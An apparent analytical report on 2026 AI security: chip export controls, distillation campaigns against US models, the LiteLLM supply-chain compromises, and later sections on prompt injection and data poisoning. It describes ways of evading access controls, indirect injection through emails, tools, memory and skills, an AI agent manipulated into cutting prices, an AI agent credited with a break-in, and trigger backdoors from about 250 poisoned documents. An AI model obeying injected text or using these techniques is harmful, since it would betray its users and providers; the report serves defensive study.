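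Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. The January 2025 plan would have restricted this, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites reporting by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were later crucial to developing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

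When the US eased its export controls in January 2026, it began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). President Trump had announced the policy in December, on condition that the US government receive a 25% payment, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026). The think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports equal to about 2.3 million H200s if the administration approved everything it covered. China's demand for the chips is less clear. The headline to a note in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, attributes to the US official David Sacks the view that China was "rejecting" the H200.

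The rule of 19 November 2026 extended export controls to rented computing power. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure in the export rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 750 H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's job among linked sites. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

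The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through remote computing (BIS, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in those countries.

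Renting chips is the clearest case of migration in this history, because it makes little sense except as a response to the controls or to a shortage of chips at home. But that migration took place within the hardware layer. It is harder to establish whether the controls also pushed developers into distillation.

### The accusations and China's reply

Anthropic published the first detailed count in February 2026. It said three Chinese companies had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic traced the exchanges through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. The metadata on some of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior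 staff.

The numbers are a poor guide to how much each company gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total, but about 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project.

In April, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology adviser, said these campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic then attributed another 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by SCSP, a Washington think tank on technology and national security.

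ThePrint reported that Anthropic raised its estimate for Alibaba in September to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The count comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). This period overlaps with the one covered by the earlier estimate, so the two Alibaba figures should not be added together.

All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused developers and publicly supports export controls. SCSP describes the earlier counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic was improving its detection during these months, which would have raised the count even if the copying had stayed constant.

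The US government added its own accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled data.

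The advisory's list of copied models is unusually specific, but parts of it are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 had come out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but their dates would still be wrong. This does not undermine the whole accusation, but it is a reason not to base a detailed timeline on the advisory.

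The advisory also stops short of claiming that Beijing directed the campaigns. It says they took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it offers no direct evidence of state coordination. The Chinese documents in the Reuters review encourage distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to use American models as teachers.

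China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. Its spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and of trying to monopolise computing power. It promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies.

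Chinese officials had been somewhat more accommodating in private. A US official told Reuters that, at a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitment.

Both governments are partly right. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. But OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic's forbid this without permission. Anthropic also does not sell access in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The American complaint is mainly about the evasion of these limits.

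### From one access route to another

Those access limits are a second hardened barrier, and there is stronger evidence that distillers got around it. The advisory describes several ways they can reach a model. They can use the developer's official programming interface, through which software sends requests to the model. They can go through a cloud provider, or through an aggregator that resells access to many companies' models and may remove details identifying the customer. They can buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among their staff. Or they can use a "transfer station", a grey-market service that passes requests on and hides their origin.

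Different companies control these routes. Anthropic can close an account on its own service, but it may know much less about a customer who buys access through a reseller. A reseller that earns money on every request probably has less reason than Anthropic to turn away a large customer, much as banks and merchants had different reasons to care about card fraud.

According to the advisory, Chinese companies spread their requests across several routes and switch automatically when one is blocked. SecureWorld reports that the advisory also describes central systems that choose among routes, partly by price. Similarly, Anthropic found in February that new accounts replaced those it banned, and that one proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

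Such a system takes money and skill to build, but afterwards each switch between routes takes almost no money or effort. Suppose a distiller has five routes, and on a given day each has a 50% chance of being closed, independently of the others. The chance that all five are closed is only about 3%. A provider that watches one route would see many successful blocks, while the distiller would rarely lose a day's work.

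An account ban is also a visible control, because the distiller knows at once that it needs another account. The advisory recommends giving suspected distillers altered or weakened answers, which are harder to notice. The agencies report that some Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A distiller that detects them can switch to another route of access, as it can after a ban.

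Two other methods avoid the pattern that Anthropic looks for. In February, Anthropic said the typical sign of distillation was a huge number of repetitive requests aimed at a few skills. In September, it alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations through Claude and used the responses as training data, according to ThePrint. Ordinary users wrote these requests, so they are as varied as normal traffic. Some also contained sensitive information, so the customers bore part of the risk.

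The distiller can also buy conversations that other people have had with an American model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as more elusive than direct attacks. The buyer does not need to send the model any requests, so closing the buyer's accounts would not help.

The order of events is consistent with distillers adopting less repetitive methods because Anthropic had learned to recognise the old one. But the live conversations may not have begun later just because Anthropic reported them seven months after its first account. Moonshot and DeepSeek may also have wanted Claude's answers for their customers as much as for training. The automatic switching is better evidence, since a system that changes route when a request fails is responding directly to blocking.

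A change of target counts as migration only if hardening caused it. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was copying an older one, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. MiniMax moved because the new model was more valuable to copy, not because Anthropic had made the old one harder to copy that day.

*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that, by November, Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the safeguards had slowed its work. This is rare evidence of a distiller's motives, but it comes from one anonymous person, who also said that Google's and Meta's latest releases had made them attractive substitutes. Google was not an entirely new target,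 since the September advisory had already listed several Gemini models among those that Moonshot copied.

Hardening the access layer seems to have hindered copying as well as shifting it to other routes. Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and one person familiar with the matter partly blamed safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, the alternative routes were slower or worse than the ones they replaced, so a provider can gain from hardening even when the attacker keeps trying.

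### Did the chip controls cause the copying?

Whether chip controls cause developers to switch to distillation depends on whether distillation was already cheaper. Suppose a Chinese developer can teach its model a skill for 100 with its own computing power, or for 40 through distillation, and chip controls raise the first cost to 150. The developer distils both before and after the controls, so they have caused no migration, even though they increase its saving from 60 to 110. If distillation had cost 120, the same controls would have made it switch. Developers have not published the figures that would show which choice was cheaper before the controls, so their effect is difficult to determine.

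There is good reason to think that developers often copied model outputs for reasons other than export controls. Companies with plenty of chips distil their own models to save money. Several of the projects in the Reuters review also had aims that would make sense without export controls. Alibaba researchers used OpenAI models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, used GPT-4o to help a smaller model learn to coordinate AI agents on programming problems. They published the work openly, as researchers usually do with ordinary techniques.

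The dates are also inconclusive. Chip controls began in October 2022, but the advisory puts the start of the organised campaigns in late 2024. Developers may have taken two years to use up their stocks of older chips and Nvidia's modified versions, or they may have started copying when there was more to copy. OpenAI released o1, which works through problems at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Shanghai researchers were already training on its answers two months later.

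The largest counts of copying came after the chip export rules were eased in January 2026. If scarce chips were the main cause, copying might have been expected to slow then. This is weak evidence against migration, because the new rule may not have put many chips in Chinese hands. The counts may also have risen because Anthropic's detection was improving and because in June it released Claude Fable 5, a stronger model that the advisory says Moonshot used to train Kimi K3.

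Developers also use chips and distillation together. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so export controls limit copying as well as direct training. Kimi K3 fits this account, since Moonshot reportedly relied on both Claude's answers and rented Nvidia hardware. A chip rule could therefore make distillation a larger part of a developer's strategy while reducing how much the developer can distill. Counting exchanges with Claude would miss the shift toward distillation if the reduction were larger.

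Much of the public dispute is about how far distillation helped China catch up. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Even if the official is right, it does not follow that chip controls caused the distillation, because a company may gain enormously from a shortcut it would have taken anyway.

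Benchmark scores cannot settle that dispute either. On an index that combines more than 50 tests, SCSP reports that the gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It then grew to about 9 by November 2025, although several of the campaigns in the advisory were under way by then. Distillation may have kept the gap from growing further. SCSP cautions that convergence "does not establish causation" and that the scores cannot separate Chinese engineering from copied ability.

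Overall, the evidence falls in the middle of the three grades, a documented sequence of events. It is strong for movement between access routes and reasonably strong for the shift from importing chips to renting them. For movement from chips to distillation, it supports only the narrower claim that the controls probably made an already attractive technique more valuable.

### Telling migration from opportunity

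A better test would compare Chinese developers with similar companies that can buy chips without restriction. Suppose that after a chip rule, requests that look like distillation rise from 100 to 300 among the Chinese developers and from 100 to 250 in the other group. The general appeal of distillation would then account for 150 of the 200 additional requests, leaving 50 that the chip rule might explain. Anthropic and OpenAI could attempt this with their own records. They would have to count suspicious patterns of requests rather than fraudulent accounts, because a developer in a country where Claude is sold has no need to lie about its location.

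The November 2026 rule offers another chance to test whether losing computing power drives companies to distil, because Chinese companies differ in how much they rent. Moonshot trains its models on computing power rented abroad, while Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips. If the loss drives distillation, Moonshot's attempts should rise relative to Z.AI's, especially after the 90-day period for existing data centres ends in mid-February 2027. But Moonshot may find other chips instead, since it is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Distillation also needs computing power, so a fall in Moonshot's attempts would not prove that the rule had no effect on its choice.

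Internal budgets and planning documents would be more direct evidence. They could show what a developer expected to pay for its own training and for distillation, and whether its choice changed when chips became harder to get. The nearest public equivalent is the former Alibaba engineer's remark, which explains why distillation appeals to a team that is short of chips but does not show whether the same team would have stopped distilling if it had enough.

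## Software suppliers and the two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

Distillers open their own accounts to reach a model, but other criminals prefer to use someone else's. For that they need a credential (a password, key or access token that proves identity to a computer system). LiteLLM, an open-source program, handles such credentials for many companies. In March and again in October 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into its official releases. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker compromises a supplier to reach its users. The company that maintains the software, also called LiteLLM, rebuilt its release process between the two attacks, so comparing them gives some idea of what one supplier's hardening changed.

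### Why attackers want a gateway

LiteLLM gives a company's programs a single way to call more than 100 models. Without it, developers would normally have to write separate code for each provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They can build LiteLLM into an application or run it as a gateway, a server that receives requests from the company's applications and passes each one to the right provider.

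The gateway needs a key for every provider it calls. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, an intruder on the gateway's server could take the keys for each model provider, the gateway's own administrator key and the password to its database. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys it keeps in the database, but the decryption key is on the gateway's server.

LiteLLM is also widely used. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on the mozilla.ai blog, puts its downloads at more than 95 million a month. Many people get it without choosing it, because they install other packages that depend on it. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 2,337 such packages.

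That reach changes the attacker's sums. In the earlier worked example, the company's data was not worth the cost of an attack. An attack on a supplier might cost 1,000 and succeed one time in five. If a malicious release then reaches 5,000 companies, and 2% of them yield something worth 100, the expected gain is

0.2 × (5,000 × 0.02) × 100 − 1,000 = 1,000

A company that nobody would attack directly can therefore still lose its credentials through its supplier.

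### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, a free security tool maintained by the company Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy automatically whenever they build a new version of their software, often on machines that also hold their passwords.

In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated workflows on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and stole a powerful access token. ARMO, a security vendor, attributes this break-in to an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw. On 1 March, Trivy's team disclosed the incident and replaced its credentials. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) concedes that the replacement "was not fully comprehensive" and that the attackers kept some access. According to an advisory in the vulnerability database GCVE, the team took a few days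 to replace the credentials and did not cancel all the old ones at once, so an attacker with one working token could have used it to steal the new ones. Microsoft (2026) also traced the later attack to access left over from the earlier incident.

On 19 March, the attackers used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also altered 76 of the 77 version tags on the component that other projects use to run Trivy on GitHub. A tag is a label, such as "0.34", that points to a copy of the code, and whoever controls the repository can point it to a different copy. Projects that relied on an altered tag therefore received different code under the same version label. The altered script ran a credential stealer before the genuine scan, so users saw the results they expected.

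Trivy's team had also hardened its releases on 4 March by turning on a GitHub feature meant to stop anyone from changing a release after publication. The attackers left only one tag alone, and it came out after that date. Aqua Security credits the feature for this in one passage of its post. In another, it says the tag already pointed to the copy of the code that the attackers were using as their base, so altering it would have caused them trouble. It also warns that GitHub's "Immutable" label does not stop someone from moving a tag, so the evidence that the feature protected this one is weak.

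LiteLLM ran Trivy in its own build system. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three mistakes that made this dangerous. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to an exact version, so the build system fetched the malicious one. All the build steps shared one environment. The passwords for publishing LiteLLM were stored permanently in that environment, so any step could read them. The company believes that the scanner copied the passwords and sent them to the attackers.

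The attackers then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates this to 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Some accounts give 27 March, probably through confusion with the compromise of a second package, telnyx, which Datadog Security Labs dates to that day and attributes to the same campaign.

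Sources disagree on how long the malicious versions stayed up. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, and Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry and breaks its figure down into the time before and after the first report, but Hnyk also used PyPI's download data, so neither figure is easy to dismiss. Neither download count is a count of victims, because one company's build system may fetch the same package dozens of times a day.

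The malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers. In one of the two versions, it ran every time Python started on the machine, even if no one used LiteLLM. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the attackers used a compromised GitHub account to close the public report of the attack, and made 70 of the company's private repositories public.

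### Mercor and the other victims

Mercor, a contractor that supplies training data to several AI laboratories, confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it. An extortion group separately claimed to have stolen the company's data. Mercor's confirmation does not establish what, if anything, the group took, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate.

By that point the attack had passed through three organisations, each of which had depended on a decision by the one before. Mercor could not cancel LiteLLM's publishing passwords, nor could LiteLLM cancel Trivy's tokens. The laboratories were a further step away, and hardening their own networks would not have protected data that a contractor held.

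LiteLLM may get too much blame for the wider damage. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reconstructed potential exposure at more than 2,500 organisations and found that 95% were exposed before the malicious LiteLLM releases appeared. SOCRadar describes those releases as the end of a five-day collection run, which would have started around the day the attackers altered Trivy. If that is right, most of these organisations lost their credentials through an earlier part of the campaign.

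### What LiteLLM hardened

Within days the company had replaced every credential the attackers might have touched, deleted about 6,000 old branches (working copies of its code that an attacker could have abused) and paused new releases. On 30 March it announced a new build and release system.

LiteLLM's most important change was to adopt PyPI's Trusted Publishing, under which a project no longer stores a permanent password. PyPI instead issues a token that works only for a release workflow the project has named in advance, and that expires so soon that a thief who copies it must use it almost immediately. LiteLLM also began to sign its releases so that users could check that they came from the company.

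| Weakness in March | Change after March | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent publishing passwords | Short-lived tokens for a named workflow | Attacker made the real workflow publish |
| All build steps in one environment | Separate environments | Attacker wrote new build jobs to collect secrets |
| Old branches open to abuse | Deleted about 6,000 | Attacker created new ones |
| Unpinned Trivy scanner | Pinned versions | No reported part |
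| No way to check a release's origin | Signed releases | The company's own system signed the malware |

With these controls in place, the March attackers could not have repeated their direct upload, because there was no permanent PyPI password to steal. Users who checked signatures would have noticed a release that had not come through the normal channel. But every change depended on the assumption that anyone issuing commands through LiteLLM's GitHub account was authorized to do so.

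### The October release

On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file that contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but failed to cancel the master key, which kept working for another 136 days.

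The internal tool needed access to GitHub so that AI agents could propose changes to the company's code. It held a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, though an engineer could have given it its own account with narrow permissions. On 10 October an attacker used the master key to enter the tool and took the owner's token. GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has passed the second login check, so the attacker could use it without passing that check.

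The same day, the attacker added small jobs to temporary branches, used them to collect two engineers' tokens and deleted the records, according to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

On 21 October, the attacker tried to change the repository that controls releases to fetch its code from a lookalike address, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". The attacker could not get the change approved under the repository's strict rules, so they switched to the owner's token and turned the rules off.

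A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that it could publish more often, and any two engineers could approve a release between them. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Wang points out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, and believes the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer traces.

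LiteLLM's system built, signed and published the malicious version at about 11:40 UTC. An outside researcher reported it at 12:06, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. The server images that many companies use to run the gateway remained available until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Those images had been safe in March because they used pinned versions and the attackers could publish only through PyPI, but in October the attacker controlled the system that produced both the PyPI package and the images.

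Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the cloud security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads of the release. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access. Wiz said this fitted a pattern called LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on a victim's account at the victim's expense. When Martin wrote, five days after the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach resulting from the release.

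### A new route or the same weakness

The table above can be read as a case of migration. LiteLLM made it much harder to steal a publishing password, and the next attacker took over the publishing system instead. When strict approvals blocked the change to the release repository, the attacker used the owner's token to get past them. Such direct evidence of an attacker changing method because of a control is rare. Switching took almost no effort because the attacker had already held the token for eleven days, and the approval rule only made the attacker easier to notice.

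But that switch took place inside a single attack. The claim that the hardening after March pushed attackers onto the October route would need evidence that somebody tried the old route, or at least considered it, and gave it up. LiteLLM's reports contain no sign of this. The two attacks may not even have been by the same people. Investigators linked the March campaign to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two alleged members, but nobody has publicly identified the October attacker.

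A second attack on such a popular package also needs no special explanation, because attackers were targeting suppliers of all kinds that year, regardless of what those suppliers had hardened. LiteLLM describes a separate campaign in May that put malicious code into more than 170 packages on npm, the equivalent registry for JavaScript, and two on PyPI, including one from the French AI developer Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it did not use Mistral's package.

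The other reading, that the same weakness persisted, fits the details better. Trivy's defenders knew that attackers had stolen a credential and replaced most of what they needed to, but they left something working. The attackers came back 18 days later. LiteLLM's defenders knew that a key had leaked and dealt with the file, but they left the key working. In both cases, the people who made the repair thought it was finished.

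Roughly speaking, the October attack was possible because LiteLLM had not cancelled the leaked key, and the March hardening explains why the attacker went through the official release system. Without that hardening, the attacker could still have used the key to get the owner's token, and the last step would have been easier. If LiteLLM had cancelled the key in May, this attack could not have started.

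The case is a documented sequence of events, the middle grade of evidence, and it is weak evidence for migration between attackers. It is relevant, though, to how defences should be counted. In its first report in October, LiteLLM said that the attacker had needed to compromise "multiple independent security controls". Wang's later account shows that the controls were not independent, because one token could switch them off. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of two approval rules. If the rules are independent, the chance of getting past both is 1%. If there is also a 5% chance that the attacker gets an owner's token that overrides both, the total is about 6%, most of it from the token. A third rule of the same kind would lower the total only to about 5%.

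This is also why the signatures failed. A signature proves that a release came from the company's system, whether or not the person operating that system was honest. In October, the signature made the malware look more trustworthy.

### AI that finds flaws

LiteLLM's own code has had many flaws, though neither attack depended on one. In September, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) described how researchers at Wiz used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search the software for places where it might run an outsider's commands. They found two serious flaws. One let a stranger open a session on part of the gateway with a made-up access token, and the researchers confirmed it on hundreds of servers. The other let someone who was already logged in take complete control of the machine. Wiz also scanned about 3,000 gateways on the open internet and found that 9.6% could be broken into without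 AI, because they either accepted the default master key or required no key.

The same month, the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. This is a more striking demonstration than Wiz's because OpenAI presumably defends itself better than most of LiteLLM's users. Both show that AI can help outsiders find a way through ordinary software. How much time and money it saves them can't be determined without a record of the hours and money spent, the failed attempts, and what the same people would have needed without a model. Still, both demonstrations fit the prediction by Carlini and colleagues that software will no longer be protected by how tedious it is to search for a way in.

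Easier searching for flaws also gives users an awkward choice. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes a computer ignore any package version less than, say, three days old. It would have protected users from both malicious LiteLLM releases, because the registry removed them within hours. But a three-day wait also delays repairs. Once a supplier publishes a repair, attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. LiteLLM (2026) says that AI agents can turn a public patch into "an immediate blueprint" for an attack. A user who hardens against poisoned updates is then exposed to known flaws for longer. PyPI advises letting security updates skip the wait, and some update tools already do so.

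Since 12 November, LiteLLM has offered a private registry that distributes fixes for the most serious vulnerabilities before the company publishes them. This hidden control helps only while it stays hidden, because an attacker with access to the registry would get the same head start as the defenders. Anyone without access has to wait for the public release. LiteLLM also asks registry users to install new code immediately, although its release system had published malware three weeks earlier.

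### AI that repairs them

Defenders can use the same models. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own software. Their head start was short, because Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding them. That matters for the programme's value, because defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them.

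Trail of Bits, a security company, also searched LiteLLM's code for vulnerabilities and proposed fixes, under a programme run in partnership with OpenAI. When LiteLLM announced the result on 23 November, it expected to need another three to four weeks to ship all the fixes. Someone has to test each fix, release it and persuade thousands of companies to install it, so a model that finds flaws faster may simply add to the backlog of unfinished fixes.

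A more ambitious approach is to rule out whole classes of flaw in advance. On 22 October, the day after the second LiteLLM attack, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. A computer can check each step of these proofs. Claude sometimes had to repair a bug before the property held. Few people used to attempt this work because it was so slow. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

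A proof covers only the property it states. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error, provided that they run sequentially and the input is below a set size. Within those limits, there is no such error for an attacker to find, which ordinary testing cannot guarantee. If many libraries had such proofs, attackers who rely on memory errors would have to find another method or give up.

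The LiteLLM attacks suggest that attackers might bypass a project's source code and tamper with its release instead. In March the code in LiteLLM's repository was clean, and the malware existed only in the packages on PyPI. In October the release system took its code from somewhere else. A perfect proof about LiteLLM's real source code would have remained true throughout both attacks, but it would not have protected anyone who installed the malicious versions. To protect users, a proof has to be tied to the exact file they download, and they have to check it with something that an attacker with a stolen credential cannot alter.

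## Attacks through the documents and training data a model reads

Someone who wants to misuse an AI agent may only need to send its owner an email, whereas the LiteLLM attackers had to get malicious code onto their victims' machines. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to browse the web, read a mailbox or run commands, and any text it reads while working can change what it does next. Developers have put a lot of effort into hardening models against malicious requests from users, but strangers can still write the web pages, emails and training data that a model reads.

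### Why a model confuses information with instructions

A language model receives its input as one long sequence of tokens. The developer's instructions usually come first, then the user's request, then any documents the agent has fetched. The model calculates

p(next token | instructions, request, documents)

and every token to the right of the bar can affect the result. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the developer and the user more authority than a document. But this is a learned tendency, and no fixed rule stops a sentence in a document from working as an order. Ordinary databases do have such a rule. A program can send the database a command and a customer's name separately, and the database will never run the name as a command, whatever the customer typed.

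Copying that rule would not be enough, because people often want an agent to follow instructions in a document. A user who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the steps in the manual. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and an attacker tries to write an instruction that seems to serve it.

Prompt injection means putting instructions into a model's input to override those of the people it is supposed to obey. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's definitions of the two forms of attack. In a direct attack, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. In an indirect attack, someone places the instructions in material that reaches the model through a tool, and the user is usually the victim. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants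 text in the model's training data so that the harmful behaviour ends up in its parameters.

### From the text box to the mailbox

A simple chatbot takes one input and gives one output, so a developer can check both. Chu points out that an agent has no single point of input, because it keeps memories, plans over many steps and uses outside tools. Each of these gives someone else a way to put text in front of the model.

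| What the agent reads | Who can write it | When it can take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Anyone with a website | When the agent visits |
| Email or shared file | Anyone who can contact the user | When the agent opens it |
| Tool description | The tool's maker | When the agent chooses a tool |
| Stored memory | Anyone who influenced an earlier session | Possibly weeks later |
| Downloadable skill | The skill's author | When the agent uses the skill |

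A tool description tells the agent what a tool is for. Users rarely see it, and Chu warns that a malicious provider could hide instructions there that make the agent hand over sensitive data. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that shows an agent how to do a particular job. Skills resemble the software packages that LiteLLM's users installed, but an attacker may not need to write any code to create a malicious one. An agent that obeys a malicious skill is doing roughly what it should, because the user has asked it to follow the skill.

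When an agent has memory, an attack can take effect long after it happens. The agent may read a harmful page during a routine search, store a false note and act on it weeks later in an unrelated task, when nobody remembers the page. In MINJA, an experiment that Chu cites, attackers who could only send an agent ordinary queries planted entries in its memory 98.2% of the time. A planted entry does harm only if the agent later uses it, which that figure does not measure.

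Researchers have demonstrated indirect attacks on widely used products. In 2025 they disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's emails and files. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), the flaw could leak data without the user doing anything. Microsoft runs the service and repaired it centrally, so its customers did not have to install an update. LiteLLM's users, by contrast, each had to find and remove the bad release.

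Chu also lists ShadowPrompt, a flaw in the browser extension for Anthropic's Claude. The flaw shows only that attackers could exploit agents' tools and suppliers, though Chu treats it as confirmation that they are actively doing so. Browser agents are an attractive target. Anthropic notes that every web page, advertisement and embedded document they load may carry malicious instructions, and that an attacker who gains influence over an agent can make it fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

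In July 2026, OpenAI described an attack on a real agent that ran a vending machine in its office. The attacker was GPT-Red, a model OpenAI had trained to find weaknesses in other models. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new $100 item at that price and cancel another customer's order (The Hacker News, 2026). The agent could not set a price below $0.50, but that limit was far too low to give much protection.

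### Poisoning the training data

An attacker who poisons training data doesn't need to find a particular user or agent. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported the largest experiment of this kind up to then. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, using more text for larger models. They mixed in documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. A model that learned the pairing wrote normally until the trigger appeared in its input, and then produced nonsense.

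The researchers found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, even though the largest dataset had more than forty times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models safer because they learn from more text. If each poisoned document contained 2,000 tokens, the 250 documents would make up about 0.008% of the smallest dataset and 0.0002% of the largest. The same pattern appeared when the researchers poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks.

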